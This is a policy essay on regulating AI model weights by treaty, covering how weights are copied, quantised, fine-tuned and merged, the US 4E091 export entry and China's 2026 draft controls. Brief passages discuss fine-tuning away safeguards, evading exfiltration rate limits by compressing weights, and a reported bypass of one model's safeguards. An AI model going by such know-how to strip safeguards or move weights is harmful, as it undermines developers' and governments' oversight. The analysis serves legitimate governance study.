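# Trained model weights as the regulated object of an AI treaty: copies, modified models and descendants

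## What trained weights are, and how they are copied and changed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine, they determine what the model does with any input. An AI treaty could require states to declare weights, guard them, keep them within their borders, refrain from publishing them or delete them. But weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and people can copy them, send them abroad, shrink them, retrain them and merge them with other weights. Such a treaty therefore has to specify which copies and descendants of a model it covers.

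Governments might want such a treaty because of the risks the most capable models could create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, covers cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control among its emerging risks. All of these can cause harm outside the country where a developer trained the model.

### From training to a file

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. When the model produces a wrong output during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens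 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then adjust the same weights in post-training, for instance to make the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer may therefore hold several versions of a model before anyone outside has seen one.

A weights file does nothing by itself. Anyone may download the weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, but running it also requires a plan of how the weights fit together, code to carry out that plan, and chips. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) in 93 layers, nearly all of them split into 896 "experts", blocks of weights of which only 16 are used for any given piece of text. Without this plan, the file is a very long list of numbers.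 K3's design was new enough that Moonshot contributed code for it to vLLM, an open-source program for running models. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors on which large models run.

Some safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, run as separate software on the company's own machines and are not part of the weights file. When Anthropic tightened security in May 2025, one reason it gave for guarding the private weights of its Claude models was that a thief could use the models without the protections it adds in deployment. Open weights can be obtained without theft. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users run such models on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do, and can adjust them as they like.

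### Size and transfer

The size of a weights file is the number of weights times the space each one takes. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes. At 4 bits each, they fill half a terabyte. The 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second transfers it in about 27 minutes.

Real files fit this arithmetic fairly well. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the published K3 weights at 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per weight. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights; the excess presumably comes from scaling factors and from parts that the company kept at higher precision. A third party, qtum, has since compressed the model much further. One version in its *Kimi-K3-GGUF* takes up about 0.58 terabytes, well under two bits per weight, and runs on a single machine with eight Nvidia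 H100 chips and 2 terabytes of memory. Smaller models take even less time to transfer. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) starts from an official 8-bit release of the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is 173 gigabytes and would take a little over two minutes to send over the same link.

| File | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
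| One trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| One trillion weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| Kimi K3 in qtum's version | 0.58 TB | 8 minutes | 13 hours |

Because weight files are large, Anthropic can make them harder to steal by limiting the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold them, so that a theft would either take very long or show up as unusual traffic. For the theft of 2 terabytes to take a year, the limit would have to be about half a megabit per second, which is slower than most home connections. The limit doesn't protect copies held elsewhere, and an intruder who compressed the weights to 4 bits each before sending them would need only a quarter of the time.

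### Copies, derivatives and distilled models

An *exact copy* has the same weights as the original, bit for bit, and making one takes only storage and a file transfer. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Exact copies are easy to recognise because they all have the same hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so it can't be used to recognise any of the other kinds.

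A *quantised copy* holds the same weights in fewer bits. In a typical scheme, a group of, for example, 128 weights shares one scaling factor, and the file records each weight as that factor times one of the sixteen values that 4 bits can express. The rounding loses some detail, but the copy keeps most of the original's behaviour. Making it requires no training, so it costs a tiny fraction of what the original did. The experiments in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used public 4-bit copies of two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with a trillion, because those fitted the available memory. Third parties had made both copies and left some of the more sensitive parts of each at 16 bits. The line between shrinking a model and altering it is not always clear. The smallest K3 file that qtum offers also drops 64 of the 896 experts from each layer. It scores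 slightly worse on a test of text prediction than the version with all the experts, but the difference is smaller than the stated margin of error.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It starts from the existing weights and changes some or all of them, usually by small amounts, and the method has no defined point at which a modified model becomes a new one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under 200 dollars of computing. K3 has forty times as many parameters, so the same job would cost around 8,000 dollars if the cost rose in proportion, which is a crude assumption. Fine-tuning can also cost far more, since it includes the post-training that leading developers do.

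The Llama experiment used an *adapter*, a small file of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour and cannot be used without it. The common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each large weight matrix W in the base model unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A square matrix with 7,168 rows, the width of K3's attention layers, has about 51 million entries. Two thin matrices of rank 16 have about 229,000 in total, less than half of one per cent as many. The adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, but anyone with both files has the base model's full abilities plus the change. Adding BA to W once and saving the result produces an ordinary fine-tuned model, which is one reason why it is hard to write rules for what counts as one model.

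A *merged model* combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. In the simplest case, somebody averages two fine-tuned versions of the same base model weight by weight, perhaps counting one parent more heavily than the other. The result usually keeps some characteristics of both. Merging requires no training or data, so it takes about as much computing as reading and writing some large files. The merged model has two or more parents, and the duties on those parents may differ.

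*Distillation*, unlike the other five routes, transfers abilities without transferring weights. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model can have a different size and architecture, and its developer may never have had access to the original's file. Collecting the outputs and training on them usually costs more than the other routes, but it can still cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. How much ability distillation transfers is an empirical question.

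One way to customise a model is to change its weights. In its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, observed that customising a model takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and it expected the gap to widen.

### How weights differ from missiles and plutonium

A state that ships a kilogram of plutonium abroad has a kilogram less at home, and an inspector with scales and an inventory can detect the loss. Observers can watch a crew cut up a missile, and the state then needs a factory to build a replacement.

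Weights have none of these properties. A state that sends a copy abroad keeps its own, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Observers can watch an operator wipe a disk, but they cannot tell whether the operator has destroyed the last copy or one of forty, and deletion leaves no physical remains to count. NTIA points out that developers cannot rescind access to published weights, because users who have downloaded them can still pass them on after every distribution platform has taken them down.

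Anyone with the weights file and some rented chips can also modify the model, wherever they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. An inspector who certifies a file learns rather little about what its users will be running even a few days later.

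Weights are easier to control than ideas because somebody has to run them. NTIA expects large and heavily used models to depend on commercial data centres, where legal demands have some force. But the eight-chip version of K3 suggests that this control weakens once outsiders start to compress a model, whatever the compressed version loses in speed and quality.

### Why a treaty might regulate weights, and what it would have to settle

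A drafter might choose to regulate weights rather than chips, facilities, training runs or developers because a rule that binds only the developer or the place of training does not cover whoever later obtains the file. Weights are also the culmination of many costly inputs, as the security researcher Sella Nevo said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. They are easier to secure than algorithmic insights, too. The research organisation RAND notes that companies can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas algorithmic insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

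In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a serious case for basing verification mainly on tracking AI chips instead, because chips come out of a narrow supply chain that inspectors can watch. They consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model. They find it more promising to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor the data centre, which means that even a rule about weights would depend on controlling a place. That seems right for models that have never left the data centre, but it doesn't help with those already in circulation.

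Whichever way a drafter leans, a law or treaty that names weights has three questions to answer:

1. Can a duty attach to the artifact? Laws ordinarily bind people and companies. A rule on weights has to pick out a set of numbers as the thing that somebody must license, declare or guard, and it has to say what becomes of the duty when the numbers are public.
2. When does a change make a new regulated object? Hardly anyone would call a quantised copy a new model, and hardly anyone would deny the name to one that has gone through months of further training. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that the European Union's AI Act speaks of models "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and that the circumstances in which this brings a modifier under the Act need more clarity.
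3. How can duties follow lineage? Williams and colleagues warn that rules on the original developer can fail when later developers, anyone from a lone individual to a large corporation, raise a model's capabilities or undo its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. A test of behaviour will not always reveal the history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that is open to misuse, where a verifier may need to know whether somebody fine-tuned the safeguards away or whether they were inadequate from the start. The first finding points to whoever modified the model, the second to its original developer.

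## The American export entry for model weights, 2025 to 2026, and the exemption for published models

For 22 months, American law contained a rule that directly regulated model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, added weights to its Commerce Control List, which covers items that may need a license to export. The new entry, 4E091 (4 is the list's category for computers and E stands for technology), was part of the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The government never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. Its drafters had to decide which copies and modified models to cover, and a treaty drafter would face the same decisions.

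### What the entry covered

4E091 applied to the weights of closed models, those whose weights nobody has published, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau used computation as a stand-in for capability because the two generally rise together and because developers fix a computing budget before they start. It said it would consider better measures if any appeared. The threshold was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold.

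Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence, as did sending them from one foreign country to another or transferring them to someone else within a foreign country. The rule's operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Officials would review applications under a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered anywhere else.

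Companies from the listed places could receive weights without an individual licence, even at sites in most other countries, if the site met security conditions. For instance, operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. An interface fast enough to let the weights out within six months could offer only a narrow service, such as answering queries. The Bureau placed no new restrictions on customers who used a model remotely without receiving the weights.

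The entry also covered weights that had never been in the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The Bureau adapted it by treating advanced chips as the "plant", or a major component of the plant, that produces the weights, so weights trained on chips subject to American rules were subject to them too. An Indian company that trained a large closed model at home on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own subsidiary in Brazil, and officials would have presumed against granting it.

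A note to this provision extended it to foreign weights that someone had trained further or modified, such as by fine-tuning or quantisation. The note set no minimum amount of change. The control therefore applies whether or not a fine-tuned version of a covered model counts as a new model, which avoids one of the hardest questions about lineage. The Bureau treated models descended from published weights differently.

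### From non-enforcement to removal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* attributes the instruction not to enforce it to Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau. The announcement referred to a rescission, but 4E091 stayed in the regulations.

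Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, about the announcement's legal status. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, that a blanket policy of non-enforcement was a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. It also found that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until the department properly rescinded it. An attempt to replace the Diffusion Rule had already stalled by then. The Bureau sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

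The formal removal of 4E091 took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the rule, which also deletes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. The rule adds a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that give significant remote computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

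The Commerce Department went back to regulating chips and the people who use them, which Scher and Thiergart would also make the main focus of verifying a treaty. But the episode is poor evidence that controls on weights fail. Industry and allied governments had protested against the whole Diffusion Rule, including its chip quotas for most of the world, and nobody ever tested the licence requirement for weights.

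### What the entry left out

The Bureau excluded all published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that "for now" the benefits of open release outweighed the risks.

The entry also excluded closed models weaker than the strongest published one, on the ground that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. It used training operations as the measure. Leaving derivatives aside, a closed model was controlled only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and at least as many as someone would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

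The remaining exclusion protected people who build on published weights. If a developer downloaded a published model, trained it further and kept the result private, the result stayed free of control as long as the extra training was small. Accounts of the limit conflict. A summary on the legal-news site Mondaq gives it as 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie gives it as 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%, whichever is higher. In both versions, the percentage sets the limit once the published model exceeds 10^26 operations. The 25% figure also appears elsewhere in the rule, as the most fine-tuning that certain approved data centres could do on a covered model. This lends Perkins Coie's version some support, though that provision deals with a different situation.

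### A worked example

Suppose that the strongest published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and that nobody knows how to match it with fewer. Companies A and B each download it, train it further and keep the results private. A adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations and B adds 3 × 10^25. Both new models have had more training than the published one, so neither is exempt as a weaker model, and whether each is controlled depends on the limit for derivatives.

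| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations added | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Total operations | 2.15 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Added, as a share of the original | 7.5% | 15% |
| Under the limit in Mondaq (here 2 × 10^25) | not controlled | controlled |
| Under the limit in Perkins Coie (here 5 × 10^25) | not controlled | not controlled |
| After release of an open model that needs 4 × 10^26 | not controlled | not controlled |

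On Mondaq's figures, only B needs a licence. The threshold is the higher of 10^25 operations and 10% of the original model's training compute, which is 2 × 10^25 here, and A reaches only the lower figure. On Perkins Coie's figures, neither company needs a licence, and B could add another 2 × 10^25 operations before needing one.

Suppose a company, possibly a competitor in another country, publishes a stronger model, and matching it takes 4 × 10^26 operations. Both A's and B's models then fall below the new threshold and are no longer controlled, whichever limit for derivatives is right, even though their files have not changed.

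A stronger open model doesn't always have this effect, because the line is measured in operations, while the Bureau's stated reason concerned capability. A new open model might beat every earlier one but, thanks to better methods, need only 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Read literally, the text would then lower the line. On Mondaq's figures, B's model would stay controlled even if it were now worse than a model anyone can download. A closed model trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which was outside the entry the day before, would come under control.

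B also seems able to get around the limit for derivatives by publishing its model halfway, after 1.5 × 10^25 operations, then starting again from a newly published base and adding the same amount in private. To catch this, an inspector would need to know which model B started from and how much training it added at each step. Those facts are in training records, not in the weights file, and the developer has an incentive to choose a favourable accounting.

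### "Published" and "in the public domain"

The Bureau based the exemption for published weights on an existing provision, section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the general American rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items. Under that section, the regulations stop applying to unclassified technology and software once they are available to the public without restrictions on their further dissemination, for example through a public library, a conference open to anyone interested or an ordinary website. For most technology, the publisher doesn't need the government's permission first. Mondaq accordingly says that "many" open-weight models would qualify, depending on their licences. A licence that forbids users to pass the file on might not meet the test.

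The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, has nearly the same exemption. Its General Technology Note and General Software Note exempt anything "in the public domain", meaning technology or software made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination. Under this definition, copyright alone doesn't take something out of the public domain. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member applies the control lists through its own law. A Chinese draft of 2026 also has a public-domain exclusion, and the EU's AI Act regulates open-source models more lightly, so negotiators from quite different legal systems would probably expect a similar provision.

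The United States has made exceptions to the exemption for published material before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption source code but refused to let him export the same code on a disk. In 1997 PGP's supporters used that distinction to export its source code, shipping it to Europe as printed books and scanning them there.

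The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the export licensing requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. By then the government had largely given way in practice, and since January 2000 it had let people post encryption source code online if they notified it.

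It never gave up the principle. The control list still carried a note, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in the Diffusion Rule, that encryption software is controlled "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". A government that wanted to control published weights could say the same of them, and with better reason. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas hardly anyone reads weights to learn what a developer thought. (Nor could anyone repeat the trick with the books. At 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3's weights would fill about a billion pages.)

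### Whether leaked weights count as published

The general definition of "published" in section 734.7 doesn't depend on who makes the material available. Under a literal reading, stolen weights count as published if the thief posts them on an open website.

Parts of the Diffusion Rule suggest otherwise. The Bureau's explanation of the rule lists "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among those who can exploit closed models, so theft alone clearly does not lift the control. The guidelines for approved data centres, as AGORA reproduces them, exempt "intentional publication" of weights, which suggests that an accidental or criminal release would not have the same effect. But neither passage deals with a file that a thief has posted and thousands of people have already downloaded.

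It is awkward to treat a leaked model either as published or as unpublished. If a leak posted online counts as publication, a thief can end the legal control on a model by posting its weights. Under 4E091, the leaked model might also have become the strongest published one, which would have ended the control on every weaker closed model. It would also have become a permitted starting point for lightly trained derivatives. If a leak doesn't count, everyone who forwards the file across a border breaks the law, and so does a developer who sends it without a licence to a customer who could download it anyway.

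A treaty could avoid the choice by making duties depend on who holds the copy. People who obtained the weights from a public source would have no duty to guard them. The developer and the state responsible for supervising it would still have to report the leak, cooperate with an investigation and protect any related weights that had not leaked. A leak would not exempt weaker models from control until the treaty's members had agreed that controlling the leaked weights was hopeless.

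### Whether the exemption rewards release

Under 4E091, an American company needed a license to send a large closed model to a single customer in Kenya, and its application faced a presumption of denial. The company could have published the same file on a public website without a license, making it available worldwide, including in every country under an arms embargo. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the entry because it tried to control weights and "then exempted most of them".

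A company that sells access to a model would lose much of that income by publishing it, which weakens the temptation to publish to avoid the controls. The Bureau found that developers held their most advanced closed weights closely. Release is more attractive when the weights no longer earn much, as with last year's model, or when a challenger wants to undercut the leader. Under a treaty, governments could also have a reason to publish. If a government had to declare its models, open storage sites to inspectors or delete certain weights, and publication ended all these duties, it could publish a model to escape them. A rule like the one for weaker closed models would make this worse, since one release could exempt a state's other models as well.

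Defenders of the exemption still have good arguments, including one about speech. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that American protections for code as speech raise real constitutional barriers to restricting published weights. The encryption cases partly support this, but they concerned source code written by people, and it is uncertain whether courts would extend them to numbers produced by an algorithm. The constitutional objection is specific to the United States, but a treaty without the United States would be of limited use, so its negotiators couldn't ignore the First Amendment.

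The argument from research seems stronger to me than the argument from speech only if it describes particular work, as CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* does.

 

Researchers who have a model's weights can fine-tune it on new data to see how its behaviour changes, or examine its parameters to learn how they produce that behaviour, which matters for auditing. The Bureau added that small groups working on safety and on defences against cyberattacks rely on open weights, as do small firms, such as the makers of many leading translation tools. Some of this work needs the most capable models available at the time, but much of it doesn't, so the argument is stronger for exempting ordinary open models than for exempting the most capable ones.

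Another argument for the exemption is that controlling published weights would be futile. Nobody can recall them, and a law loses respect when thousands of people break it by sharing a file. The Bureau reasoned similarly when it chose not to control closed models below 10^26 operations, because such models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. But this argument applies to copies that are already public. The first release of a very large model is easier to control, since only a few developers can make one. An American export rule does not reach a foreign developer that trains on chips outside American jurisdiction and publishes the result, but a treaty that covered the main AI-producing states would.

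The Bureau's own reasons for licensing closed weights count against the exemption. It presumed against exports because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full capabilities, and because further spread would then be hard to stop. Publishing the weights also gives such groups permanent access and makes spread hard to stop, and it lets users pass on versions without the original safeguards. NTIA concedes that people get around the safeguards of closed models too, for instance with clever prompts, but finds that open models have far fewer safeguards. In January 2025 the Bureau could license closed weights and still exempt open ones because it believed that open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It promised to keep watching the risks, and its reasoning does not support keeping the exemption once an open model becomes as dangerous as the closed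 models under control.

A treaty could keep the exemption for weights that were public before it came into force, and for anyone who later downloads a published file, but require a developer to have a covered model assessed before its first release. This would remove most of the incentive to publish. It would also amount to requiring a licence to publish, which Bernstein went to court to fight.

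## What counts as exporting a model: the American letters and the Chinese draft of 2026

An export control applies only to exports, and exporting a chip means shipping it. Under 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted transfers of model weights as exports, but not remote queries. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also treated a foreigner's queries as an export, even though the weights stayed on American servers. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to require licenses for transfers of weights but not for queries. A treaty that limits the transfer of models would need its own definition of a transfer, and the June and October measures are the most developed attempts at one.

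### The letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and doesn't have to publish them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. In American export law a foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.

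In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) traces the letter to an Amazon researcher's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, who feared that attackers would use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic objected that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months. It also said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

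In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He did not exempt Fable 5, so for the next few days those staff could use Mythos but on paper still needed a licence for Fable.

Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to a National Law Review article from later that month. The department published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and outsiders have had trouble determining which restrictions still apply. According to a heading in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government office, the department had withdrawn its order on Anthropic's models by 6 July, though this may refer only to Fable.

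Anthropic could comply because it held the weights and its customers had no copies. By its own decision, it ended all use of two models worldwide, and it restored one of them nineteen days later. If customers had held the weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped them from running the models.

### Whether access can be an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

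Neither provision had supported a control like this before. Someone who queries Fable 5 sends text to a data centre and gets text back, but receives no part of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website.

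The department's best argument probably rests on the "deemed export" rule. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, even if no document leaves the building. Reddie explains that, on this logic, giving someone access to a model resembles teaching them controlled technical knowledge. The letter of 26 June mentions deemed exports.

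The analogy works for some outputs. A user who obtains a working exploit keeps it and has learned something the government might reasonably control. But in that case the answer crosses the border, and its sensitivity depends on the question. A customer in Lyon who asks Fable 5 for a soup recipe receives no controlled technology. The June letter made no distinction between these cases.

Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, also object that the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter doesn't identify that item. The firm accepts that public evidence supports a worry about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using a provision tied to particular countries to require licences for every foreigner. It also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Bureau power over remote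 access, as a sign that the Bureau lacks this power now. The bill is only suggestive evidence, since legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute about whether it already exists.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a judge to annul the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority. Fable's return may leave the court little to decide. Anthropic complied without waiting for a ruling, and a government that can switch off a model for three weeks before a judge rules has considerable power even if it later loses the case.

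At the G7 summit that June, President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access to its AI overnight, both the economies that build on it and the American companies would suffer. If a treaty counted access as export, the few states that host leading models could withhold them from everybody else by refusing licences. Other states would then have a stronger reason to want weights on their own soil, which would mean more copies to guard.

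The November rule that removed 4E091 also dealt with remote access, but only to chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre buying its chips gives a Chinese company, for example, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If a data centre begins such a service later, it needs authorisation too. The Bureau did not have to call renting computing power an export, because it attached the condition to the hardware. The rule doesn't restrict who may query a model or receive its weights.

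### What the Chinese draft would control

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The government has used it to protect leading industries. The translators of the Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) read the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them. Beijing added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

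In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on foreign downloads of open weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but intended to leave cloud use open, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*, which cites the Financial Times. On 16 October the two ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the announcement as a consultation draft, though the firm seems to have written it before the deadline. The licence requirements are therefore proposals, and only a duty to register exports is known to be in force.

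The central entry would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives three alternative tests, any one of which is enough:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The computing threshold is the same as that of 4E091, but it would cover very little for now. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The same article lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The parameter test suits an industry that is short of chips and builds mixture-of-experts models,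 which can be very large but take less computation to train than other models of the same size.

Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they can stay just below the threshold, as ChinaTalk notes. They could also shrink a finished model. Removing about 260 of the 896 experts in each layer of Kimi K3, for example, would take it below two trillion parameters, though it might no longer perform well. qtum removed 64 per layer with little measurable loss, but removing four times as many would presumably do more damage.

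The ranking test is much vaguer. It refers to "mainstream" evaluators and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, and to measures including overall performance, specialised tasks, call volume, safety and training efficiency. The draft doesn't name any ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Including call volume means the test could cover quite ordinary models. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, according to the National Law Review, so a cheap and popular one might well reach a top ten for usage.

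The ranking that counts is the one at the time of export, so a model could need a licence one month and not the next if competitors overtake it. A model above two trillion parameters stays covered, however old, until the ministries revise the catalogue. They have promised to remove outdated technology. 4E091 instead released closed models from control automatically when a stronger open model appeared.

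Besides finished weights, the draft covers key checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training), underlying source code, architecture designs and methods for faster training and operation. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies to check whether they are supplying any of these separately, even if they never deliver a complete model. A treaty on weights would need at least the provision on checkpoints. A version saved shortly before the end of training can be nearly as capable as the final one, and a rule that covered only the released file would not restrict it.

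Separate entries in the Chinese draft depend on a model's training data. Developers could not export a model offered as a service if they had trained it on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. They would need a licence if they had used "important data", the class below. They would be exempt from the licence if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and they met conditions on safeguards and on what the model can reproduce. Jincheng Tongda & Neal observe that these restrictions apply even if the data never leave China.

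The exception is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and then fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of important data. The important data makes up 0.05% of everything the model has learned from, but 100% of the fine-tuning set. An inspector would need the training records to know that the developer had used important data.

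### Publication, licences and registration

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces in full a question-and-answer text in which the Ministry of Commerce says it does not intend to control AI technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release or academic papers. Open-sourcing a restricted technology would count as an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says that in most cases the company could go ahead with the export as soon as it files. Kimi K3 is over the parameter limit but already public, so anyone could pass it on. If Moonshot AI released a successor of the same size after the draft became law, it would need an automatic licence first, but after publication everyone else would be free to share the file.

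In the United States, a developer of a comparable model needs no permission to publish. The Chinese procedure gives the government notice before an irreversible release and requires the developer to take some formal step. It is not a safety assessment, though a treaty might require one at that point. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether the system of automatic licences will amount to extra paperwork or become a new way to control open-source AI. The answer would depend largely on whether officials may refuse or delay a licence.

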